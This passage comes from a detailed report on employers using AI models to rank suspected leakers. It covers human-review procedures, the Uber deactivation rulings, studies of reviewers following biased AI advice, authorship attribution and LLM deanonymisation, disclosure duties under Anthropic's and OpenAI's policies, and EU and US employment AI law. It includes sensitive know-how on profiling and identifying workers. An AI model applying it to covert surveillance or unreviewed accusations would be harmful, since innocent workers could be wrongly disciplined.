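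A ranking is harder to interpret than a flag because somebody is always at the top, even if the leaker isn't on the list. The firm should therefore tell the tool it can report that no one stands out.

### A procedure for the review

The following steps would make a review of a leak finding meaningful on most readings of the word.

1. See the underlying records. The reviewer should open the original messages and logs, because a model's summary can misquote a message or leave out the reply that explains it. It is best to do this before reading the ranking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, warns that an interface can anchor reviewers on the model's score and make unsupported reasons look authoritative.
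2. Look for innocent explanations. A worker may have opened the memo at midnight because she was working in another time zone, or written to the journalist about a school fundraiser. A colleague may have used her unlocked laptop. The reviewer should write down what each explanation would predict and then check it. For example, if backup software opened the file, it probably opened hundreds of others in the same minute.
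3. Consider people the tool could not see. They might include an assistant who printed the memo, an executive whose mailbox the firm left out of the search, an outside lawyer with an earlier draft or anyone who heard the contents in a meeting. If there are many such people, the reviewer should be closer to the third row of the table than the second.
4. Hear the worker. She needs to know what the firm thinks she did and which records it relies on, and she needs time to answer before anyone decides. "The system identified you" gives her nothing to respond to. If she offers an explanation, someone should check it.
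5. Write independent reasons. The reviewer should explain in their own words which evidence supports the conclusion, why the other explanations failed and where they disagreed with the model. A useful test is to delete every reference to the model's ranking and see whether the reasons still support the sanction. If Claude writes the reasons, they are not independent of Claude.
6. Keep the investigator separate from the decision-maker. An investigator who has spent three weeks building a case against someone will find it hard to notice that the case is weak. The firm has to arrange this at the start, since the decision-maker shouldn't have taken part in the search. A small firm may need to use a director from another department or an outsider.

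Neither company's policy lists these steps, so the table separates steps the policies' wording supports from those that are only good practice. The table assumes that the employment rule applies. The law may separately require some of these steps.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| See the underlying records | Probably required, because it is hard to review a finding meaningfully without them | Not specified |
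| Look for innocent explanations | Probably required to some extent, for the same reason | Not specified |
| Consider people the tool could not see | Good practice, though the reviewer is responsible for an error it would have caught | Good practice |
| Hear the worker | Good practice | Good practice |
| Write independent reasons | Good practice | Good practice |
| Separate investigator and decision-maker | Good practice; one qualified person may do both jobs | Good practice |

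An employer could thus satisfy both policies without speaking to the worker, but that would be a serious mistake, as Uber found in the Netherlands.

### The Uber ruling

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company said that its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision. Under internal protocols, those employees had to consider facts besides the software's findings. The drivers argued that no human had meaningfully intervened, and that Uber had therefore broken the EU's restrictions on decisions based solely on automated processing.

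WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the lower court ruled in 2021 that Uber's process involved human intervention because the two employees had to agree before closing an account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers.

The appeal court reached that conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati reports that Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after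 a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation.

Uber's process failed because Uber couldn't show that its two reviewers, unanimity rule or written protocols had affected the result, even though the process looked better on paper than many employers' would. An employer should therefore record what each reviewer read, what they asked and how often reviewers rejected the tool's findings. The interview mattered as evidence that a person had considered the case, so a five-minute call after the firm had already chosen a replacement would probably count for much less.

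The ruling interprets data protection law and doesn't bind Anthropic or OpenAI in interpreting their own policies. But BDK Advokati concludes from it that the person intervening must have the authority and competence to change the decision, a requirement very close to Anthropic's standard. An employer that failed the court's test would have trouble arguing that its review was meaningful under Anthropic's policy.

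Temporary measures can cause the same problem. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying in a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. An agent that locks a suspected leaker's account until someone can look at the case does something quite similar.

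### Whether reviewers correct the model

Experiments on hiring suggest that many reviewers follow a model's advice even when it is biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom gave usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the applicants, two White and two from one other racial group, were about equally qualified. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, some of which were racially biased.

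Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose White and non-White applicants at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When the AI had a more moderate bias, based on the behaviour of real models, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, those shown an AI that recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than with no AI.

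The study's design may exaggerate how readily a reviewer would accept a false accusation. The four main applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. Wilson and colleagues also excluded rounds in which someone chose the fifth, unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended, so the results can't show whether people reject advice that is plainly wrong. Still, 40 people who all opened the same memo are also effectively tied until someone finds better evidence.

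Brief training may help, but the evidence is thin. The University of Washington (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper, task order had an overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Professionals seem to be affected too. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured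 men. The researchers paid participants according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, and told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, despite the warning. In a conference abstract on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported that participants followed the AI in 55% of cases. Someone choosing between two applicants at random would agree with a recommendation about half the time, so participants were far from obeying the AI blindly. But they didn't direct their disagreement at the AI's mistakes. Some overrode the fair AI to follow their own prejudices, and in interviews participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that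 human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters produced lists fairer to women and men than the AI alone did. The lists were fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. But the study measured gender balance rather than accuracy, so a fairer list may be no better at finding the right person.

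Overriding a tool more often doesn't always improve decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms, which found worse hires, on average, where managers made more exceptions. The review cautions that this doesn't mean less human discretion is better everywhere. An employer therefore can't judge its leak reviewers by how often they reject the tool's findings, although a reviewer who has never rejected one deserves a closer look.

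### Attributing a text to its author

Reviewers should be especially careful when a model attributes writing to a particular person. Authorship attribution compares an anonymous text with samples from known people and picks the closest match. It is relevant only if the leaker wrote something, such as a covering note to the reporter or an anonymous post. It does not help identify who passed on a memo that someone else wrote, and the words in the news article are mostly the journalist's.

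*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan et al., 2012) tested the method on writing from 100,000 blog authors. The software's first guess was right in just over 20% of cases, which is remarkable with so many candidates but far too low to justify dismissing anyone. When the software could decline to answer if it was unsure, over 80% of its guesses were right, but it identified only about half as many authors.

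Language models have made it easier to identify people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous online profiles. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. But their system drew on details that people had revealed about themselves, such as their interests and careers, so the result doesn't show that a model can recognise a colleague's style in a three-line note.

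Identifying an author in an office is harder in some ways. There are fewer candidates, but they may use the same templates and jargon, and many may use AI to tidy up their emails. The reviewer can test the model by adding writing samples from ten people who couldn't have written the note, such as staff who joined after it appeared. If the model picks one of them with the same confidence, its confidence is very weak evidence of who wrote the note.

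### Whether review mainly shifts blame

Critics could fairly object that a review requirement protects the developer and the employer more than the worker. Anthropic's policy makes a person at the customer responsible for the accuracy of the decision, although that person didn't build the model and may not know why it ranked one reader above another. If reviewers tend to follow the model, as the experiments suggest, the requirement won't catch many errors. But when the firm dismisses the wrong worker, everyone else can point to the manager who signed the letter. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the biased-hiring experiment, told the University of Washington that she did not "want to place all the responsibility on people using AI". She said the scientists who build the systems must also reduce the systems' biases, and that policy is needed too.

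The argument for requiring human review is that someone at the employer has to be responsible, because only the employer can interview the worker or find out who printed the memo. Without the requirement, the developer still wouldn't be responsible for a wrongful dismissal, and the employer could say that the software had decided. A court can also test whether the review was adequate. Uber's drivers succeeded in part because the company claimed that people had made the decisions but couldn't show what those people had done.

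The strength of the objection depends on how much the review improves the result. The earlier figures give a rough estimate. If the leaker is certainly one of the 40 readers, a flagged worker is the leaker about 70% of the time. A reviewer who approves every flag takes on the blame but leaves that figure unchanged. If the reviewer instead clears 80% of the innocent people whom the tool flags and wrongly clears 10% of leakers (both rates are assumptions), the chance that a worker who fails the review is the leaker rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.078), or about 91%. This review prevents most of the wrongful findings, but about one in eleven of the workers who fail it would still be innocent.

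An employer can check whether a reviewer is judging independently of the model by giving a second person the same records without the model's ranking and comparing their conclusions. If the first reviewer agrees with the model much more often than the second does, the first is probably relying too heavily on the ranking. The employer should also protect reviewers who clear a suspect, because if they can get into trouble only for clearing a leaker, approving the model's choice will be safer for their careers.

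## Telling the worker that AI was used

Under Anthropic's policy, an employer that bases a disciplinary decision on Claude's recommendation has to tell the worker that it used AI. One clear sentence in the dismissal letter would probably be enough. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't require the employer to tell her. An employer can therefore comply with both policies without giving the worker any information that helps her contest the finding.

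### What the notice has to contain

Anthropic says the worker must learn that "AI was used to produce it", where "it" could mean the decision or the recommendation behind it. If "it" means the decision, "we used AI in reaching this decision" is enough. If "it" means the recommendation, she should also learn that the AI recommended something. That tells her more, because a firm could use AI in a decision just to sort emails by date. An employer can satisfy both readings by writing "we based this decision on a recommendation that we produced with AI".

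The worker must also be told "clearly", so euphemisms are risky. Most readers of a letter that mentions a "digital forensics platform" wouldn't realize that AI was involved.

The employer doesn't have to name the model. Where their disclosure rules applied, Anthropic's 2023 and June 2024 policies required businesses to say that they were using "our services", which literally meant Anthropic's. Naming the model still helps the worker look up which developer's rules applied. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from making public statements about their relationship with OpenAI without written permission, but a private letter to one worker would hardly count as one.

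Anthropic's rule also covers anyone who "receives advice" based on a High-risk AI Recommendation. If an investigator sends a manager Claude's memo naming a worker, the manager arguably receives advice, so the investigator should tell the manager that AI produced it. Anthropic may not have had managers in mind, since it describes the requirements as protection for the people affected. But disclosure is still useful, because a manager who thinks a colleague spent a week writing the memo will probably check it less carefully.

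### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's current service terms, like its usage policy, don't require an employer to tell a worker that AI was used. They do require customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, to clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated. A firm that announced a dismissal in such a voice would have to disclose that the voice was AI-generated, but not that AI analysis led to the dismissal.

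The service terms do protect staff in one situation. A leaker might have pasted the memo into the firm's own ChatGPT Enterprise workspace, perhaps to summarize it for a journalist, and administrators may be able to read what staff have typed there. The employer is responsible for obtaining "all necessary consents" from those users. This requirement covers access to the conversations and doesn't entitle the worker to be told about AI's part in a later decision.

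Under OpenAI's policy, an employer doesn't have to tell a worker that AI was used, but it may not use ChatGPT to lie about it. OpenAI bans using its services for "deceit", which would cover having ChatGPT write a letter claiming that investigators found all the evidence by hand. A manager's spoken lie might fall outside the ban, because he didn't use the service to tell it. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to create misleading information about people or procedures. It also prohibits creating falsified employment records, so a firm that forgot to send the notice may not have Claude produce a backdated one.

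Anthropic's 2023 and June 2024 policies also banned presenting the model's results as human-generated. This could matter in an older case because, although a worker under investigation usually had no right to a notice under those versions, her employer still couldn't present Claude's findings as the work of a human investigator.

### When the notice is due

Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for disclosing that AI was used in a decision, although it requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Readers of ConductAtlas' machine-written summary could conclude that both the review and the disclosure must happen before anyone delivers a recommendation, but the policy sets that timing only for the review.

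The duty can hardly arise before the firm makes a decision, because only then does a worker become "the subject of a decision". The latest acceptable time is less certain, but a year's delay would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated aim that the affected person "knows" AI was involved. The most natural time is when the firm tells her what it has decided.

Each decision needs its own notice. If the firm suspends a worker based on Claude's memo and dismisses her three weeks later, it should tell her about the AI when the suspension begins. If the manager then asks Claude to choose between dismissal and a final warning, a notice that mentioned only Claude's role in the finding doesn't clearly cover its role in choosing the penalty.

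### Workers the firm searched and cleared

The firm will never make a decision about most of the people whose messages it searches, so Anthropic's rule doesn't entitle them to a notice. In the hypothetical investigation, these people include any of the memo's 40 readers whom the firm never considered individually.

Under this wording, the firm should tell a worker it considered if Claude recommends clearing her and the firm agrees, because the firm has based a decision on Claude's recommendation. If Claude accuses her and a reviewer rejects the accusation, the decision goes against the recommendation, so it probably isn't "based on" it and the firm needn't tell her. Yet she has more reason to want to know in the second case, especially if the accusation stays in a file that a future manager might read.

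Once the case is closed, a firm could reasonably tell everyone whom the tool singled out, and delete the accusation from the files of those it cleared unless it must keep the record. Telling them earlier might do more harm than good, because some would worry for weeks about a suspicion that a reviewer was about to dismiss, and their colleagues might find out.

### Whether a staff handbook is enough

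A general notice in a staff handbook probably doesn't satisfy Anthropic's rule. The worker has to learn that AI "was used" to produce something about her, and she can learn from a handbook written two years earlier only that the firm might use it. A sentence deep in a long handbook is also a poor way to inform her clearly.

Even if a firm promises in its handbook to use AI in every leak investigation, a worker disciplined after one would still have to infer whether the firm relied on an AI recommendation in her case. The employer's best argument would be that the handbook lets her work out that AI was involved. But adding a sentence to the decision letter is so easy that there is no good reason to risk relying on that argument.

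A handbook notice still has other uses. Notification matters under Anthropic's rule on trustworthiness scores, and a notice can support a clause in which staff agree to monitoring. OpenAI's terms for individual accounts also let OpenAI move a work-email account into the employer's workspace without notifying the user first, if the employer has already told the user that it may monitor and control the account.

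### Evidence and error rates

Anthropic's policy doesn't require the employer to share the evidence, the model's reasoning or its error rate with the worker, though the law may require more. Under the policy alone, a worker could learn that AI had recommended her dismissal without finding out which email it relied on.

The firm will rarely know its tool's error rate, and a vendor's figure from another task could be misleading. The firm can more easily disclose how many people the tool searched and how many it flagged, and these numbers can be informative. If the tool flagged two of the 40 readers and there was only one leaker, at least one flag must be wrong. Unless other evidence separates the two workers, each has at most a 50% chance of being the source.

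The firm has good reasons to withhold some things, such as the other suspect's name and colleagues' private messages, but it can usually remove those from the records it shares. If a message is too sensitive to show the worker even in part, the firm should consider whether it can fairly rely on that message.

### Secrecy during the search

Employers have a serious argument for keeping a leak investigation secret at first. A leaker who learns of the investigation can delete chats, throw away a printout, warn the journalist or agree on a story with a colleague. If the firm told all 40 readers about the investigation, it would also alert the leaker.

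The strength of this argument depends on where the evidence is. Once a firm has copied its access logs and archived email, a worker usually can't destroy that evidence, so early notice mainly endangers evidence on personal phones and in people's memories. The firm may have no right to search those phones anyway. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify in the first few days, and a firm that still wants it after two months should be able to name the evidence it is protecting.

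The worker argues that a notice in the dismissal letter comes too late. By then the manager has committed to a conclusion, and she may have lost access to the mailbox that contains her defence, along with other evidence. Suppose a colleague leaked the memo from her unlocked laptop while she was out of the building. The door records would show that she was out, but the firm keeps them for only 90 days. If it dismisses her on day 100 and only then tells her what it found, she can no longer prove she was out. An appeal might help, but she would have to persuade the firm to admit a mistake.

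Anthropic's policy doesn't resolve this conflict. It has no exception for secret investigations, but the firm doesn't need one while it is only searching. The 2023 policy was stricter about secrecy. It banned businesses from "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals", and its description of the ban included gathering information to report on someone's identity, which is close to what investigators do when they look for a leaker. The current tracking ban depends on consent instead, so a firm may search secretly if its staff have already agreed to that kind of search.

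### A staged approach

An employer can meet much of both its own need for secrecy and the worker's need for notice by giving notice in stages, because the two needs mostly arise at different times.

Before it monitors anyone, the firm tells all staff which systems it may search, that it may use AI to do so, and that it will tell them before any disciplinary hearing based on the results. It has to give this notice well before a leak, because a notice sent the morning after leaked material is published warns the leaker. Even an early notice may persuade a careful leaker to use a personal phone, though such a person would probably have done that anyway.

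During the search, the firm says nothing to individual suspects. It first copies the relevant records and stops any automatic deletion, which preserves evidence that could help an innocent worker as well as the firm. Someone outside the investigation should approve the silence in writing for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and extend it only for a specific reason. During that period, the firm has to avoid acting against anyone on Claude's advice. If it suspends a suspect because of Claude's memo, it has made a decision and can no longer keep silent with her.

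The firm then gives the suspect a specific notice several working days before the hearing. A guilty worker might use that time to invent an explanation that fits the evidence. The investigator can reduce this risk by interviewing her first and recording her account, then giving her the records before the hearing. If two suspects might be working together, the firm should notify both at the same time.

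This approach works badly when a leak is still in progress and the firm has to lock a worker out at once. In that case, the firm should give her the notice when it locks her account and hold the hearing soon afterwards, with copies of whatever she needs from the account. The approach also assumes a hearing, so an employer that normally dismisses people without one would have to add at least a chance to reply in writing.

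Neither developer requires these stages, but a specific notice before the hearing should also satisfy Anthropic's disclosure rule, provided the firm doesn't use Claude for a further recommendation afterwards. Early notice spares the firm an argument about whether its final decision was "based on" the recommendation, because the worker already knows that AI was used. Repeating the sentence about AI in the decision letter would still be sensible.

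### Two notices for the hypothetical firm

The first notice meets Anthropic's minimum. The firm puts it in the dismissal letter.

> We have decided to dismiss you for giving an internal memo to a journalist. We based this decision on a recommendation that we produced with AI.

The second goes to the worker a week before her hearing. The details are invented.

> We are considering whether you gave the memo about office closures to a journalist. We have not made a decision. We used an AI tool to search the 1 to 7 March work emails and chats of the 40 people who opened the memo. It flagged two people and rated you the more likely source. It relied on two records, and we enclose copies. They show that you opened the memo at 11:52 p.m. on 3 March and emailed the journalist the next morning. We do not know how often the tool flags innocent people. It had no access to printouts, personal phones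 or conversations. Priya Shah, who took no part in the search, will hear your case on 24 March and can reject the tool's recommendation. Before then, you can send her your explanation, name witnesses and ask for other company records. We have preserved your mailbox and the access logs.

The first notice tells the worker that AI was involved, but she can only deny the accusation in general terms. She might reply to the second that she works in the press office, that her director had asked her to check the memo's figures that night, and that her email answered the journalist's question about an unrelated event. Priya Shah can check each claim. The worker can also point out that the tool flagged someone else, and ask what evidence, apart from the tool's rating, distinguishes the two of them.

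The second notice takes more work to prepare and commits the firm to specific claims that may be wrong. A firm that can't say in the notice which records the tool relied on isn't ready to hold the hearing.

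## Laws that govern the same decision

An employer that follows both developers' policies must also follow the law where the worker is. European law generally gives workers more protection than the policies do. Most American states require less of employers than Anthropic does, although California, Colorado and Illinois have passed rules on AI in employment decisions. In many countries, some leaks are also lawful, and the employer can't punish the source of a lawful leak even if it reviewed the evidence carefully.

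### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems intended for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III. The employment entry, as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, covers systems for decisions on the "termination of work-related contractual relationships" and systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An agent built to rank staff by how likely they are to have leaked a memo probably fits the second description. The employer could argue that investigating one past act isn't monitoring, but that argument is hard to sustain if the agent reads weeks of messages.

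The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, whereas the duties in Anthropic's policy depend on what the model recommends in each case. A purpose-built leak-finding agent can therefore be high-risk under the Act even in an investigation that names nobody. A general office assistant normally isn't high-risk, but under Article 25, an employer that turns one into a tool for evaluating workers can take on the duties of a provider, the company that develops a system. These duties include risk management and technical documentation, and are much heavier than those of an employer that buys a finished product.

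Having a manager make the final decision doesn't change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*, human involvement is a condition of compliance under the draft but doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* adds that a system may be high-risk if decision-makers systematically rely on its "automated risk flags", even when a human formally decides.

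The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, much as Anthropic's policy excludes internal analysis. But it never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's reliability or behaviour, and Faegre Drinker (2026) gives monitoring tools that score behaviour as an example. The Act is therefore clearer than Anthropic's policy on how to treat a ranked list of suspects. A list that the security team keeps to itself may count as internal analysis under the policy, but producing it is profiling under the Act. A tool that only finds the file matching a news article could still qualify for the exemption.

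The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems, sixteen months later than originally set. A system on the market by then may be exempt from most of the duties until its design changes significantly.

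From that date, an employer using a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work. A general notice would probably satisfy this duty, so the employer wouldn't have to warn a suspect just before a search. The employer must separately tell people when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A worker who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, whereas Anthropic requires only that someone tell the worker that AI was used.

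The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since 2 February 2025. It is narrower than the developers' bans because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. Searching emails for signs of resentment therefore doesn't breach it, though it probably breaches the developers' policies.

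The Act also applies to employers outside the EU if someone uses the AI system's output in the EU, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It would cover an American head office that uses AI to rank suspects in its Dublin branch and sends the results to a manager there.

### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to these investigations. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a dismissal does. An employer would struggle to rely on any of the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with explicit consent. Letting software dismiss someone is rarely necessary, and workers can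 seldom consent freely.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give employers, who nearly always have a manager sign the letter. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

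An outside investigator that sells an employer a ranked list of suspects is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The ruling applies less clearly when a firm's own security team ranks staff for a manager, because the firm is responsible for both the ranking and what the manager does with it. But keeping the work in-house is unlikely to help the firm, because a court could still find that the ranking was itself the decision, or that the manager's role was only symbolic, as in Uber's case.

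Article 22 doesn't apply when a manager really considers the evidence, so in that case it requires less than Anthropic's policy, but other parts of the GDPR still apply. The worker can ask for a copy of her personal data, which may include the messages and log entries the firm used against her, subject to other people's rights. Where Article 22 applies, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained this phrase in an Austrian case, in which a phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company that made the automated assessment had to explain how it had actually used CK's data, and handing over a formula would not be enough. A suspected leaker might therefore learn that the tool gave great weight to her opening the memo at midnight.

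The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check the current text before relying on it.

The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. Employers may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, though strict limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information or trade union membership. They must tell the worker about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase close to Anthropic's "meaningfully review". But a British employer could lawfully let software dismiss someone and provide human intervention afterwards, if ordinary employment law allowed the dismissal, whereas Anthropic's policy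 requires the review before the decision.

### California's law on AI and dismissal

California has passed the American law closest to Anthropic's employment rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, but the law is narrower than that. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids an employer to rely "solely" on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. (GovBuddy's own summary mentions a need for the worker's consent, which the enacted text doesn't contain.)

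If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Anthropic's policy doesn't expressly include these rules, although a qualified reviewer would be unwise to approve a finding they couldn't support.

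SB 947 is weaker in other respects. The person who corroborates the decision needs no particular training and may use the same data as the system, so they could confirm a false accusation from the same misleading log. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the phrase. An employer that found one incriminating email through an AI ranking will probably say that it relied on the email, not the ranking.

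The law covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes databases and tools for managing access, so a list of the 40 people who opened the memo shouldn't be covered, but a ranking of them should be. If Claude wrote a five-page report about one suspect, the employer might argue that it isn't simplified, but the report's conclusion that she is the likely source is still a classification.

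In California, an employer that relied primarily on the system must give the worker a separate written notice, in plain language, when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a human corroborated the output, name a contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The sentence in a dismissal letter that would satisfy Anthropic doesn't meet this requirement.

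She can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. Earlier versions of the bill would have given her a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data, according to the amendments recorded in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A description is less useful than a copy if she wants to show that the tool misread a message. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered independent contractors and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

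Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts AI-powered workplace surveillance tools from 1 January 2027. It bans using them to infer emotions, except for safety. CBS News describes the ban as one on using biometric data, but National Law Review mentions no such limit, so an employer would need to check the law's definitions to know whether it may analyse the mood of emails. National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* says the law also bars using facial recognition to make inferences for firing or discipline, with some exceptions.

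### California's privacy rules

By 1 January 2027, larger businesses in California must also comply with the state privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules cover suspensions and terminations, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This test comes close to defining Anthropic's term "meaningfully review", and employers anywhere could use it for that purpose.

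If nobody does that, the business must give the worker notice before using the technology and let her opt out. The business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. SB 947 expressly leaves these rules in place, so a business may have to comply with both the bill and the rules.

### Illinois and Colorado

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline or discharge. House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act, also forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. The law doesn't require human review. An Illinois employer that uses OpenAI's models in such a decision has to tell the worker under state law, although OpenAI's usage policy doesn't require it.

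Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with SB26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay them. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says the law covers employment decisions about access, eligibility or compensation, but doesn't mention dismissal. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) reads the law as potentially covering tools that support discipline or termination, which makes sense because a dismissed worker loses access to her job.

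Colorado's law is clearer than Anthropic's policy about preparatory work. According to Venable, it excludes tools that only summarize, organize or draft material for human review, unless they generate a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference that materially influences the outcome. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* reports that output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A ranked list that led the manager to the dismissed worker would probably meet that test.

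The employer must notify people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what role the technology played. The worker can then correct factual errors in her data and request meaningful human review. She may therefore get that review only after losing her job, which wouldn't satisfy Anthropic's usage policy.

| Law | Start date | Human involvement | Telling the worker |
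|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | Oversight by competent people with authority | Before use, and an explanation on request |
| GDPR | In force | No solely automated dismissal without an exception | Privacy notice, and access to her data on request |
| UK data protection law | New rules since February 2026 | On request, after a solely automated decision | Information about a solely automated decision |
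| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Corroboration if the employer relies primarily on the output | Separate written notice with the decision |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Real human involvement takes the decision outside the rules | Before use, if the rules apply |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | None | Notice that the employer uses AI |
| Colorado, SB26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Review on request, after an adverse decision | Notice of use, and a description within 30 days of an adverse decision |

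### When the leak itself is lawful

The rules above govern how an employer reaches its decision, while laws on whistleblowing and collective action limit the reasons for which it can dismiss someone. An employer can therefore identify the leaker correctly, follow every procedure and still dismiss her unlawfully.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, the environment and data protection. The worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true, whatever her motives. The conditions for going to the press are stricter. She is generally protected if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. A worker who gives a newspaper an embarrassing memo about executive bonuses usually isn't protected.

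California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone inside the firm with authority over them or the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists among the recipients. The law also protects workers whose employer only believes they made such a report. If an AI tool wrongly identifies a worker as the source of a tip to a regulator and the firm dismisses her for the tip, the dismissal is unlawful.

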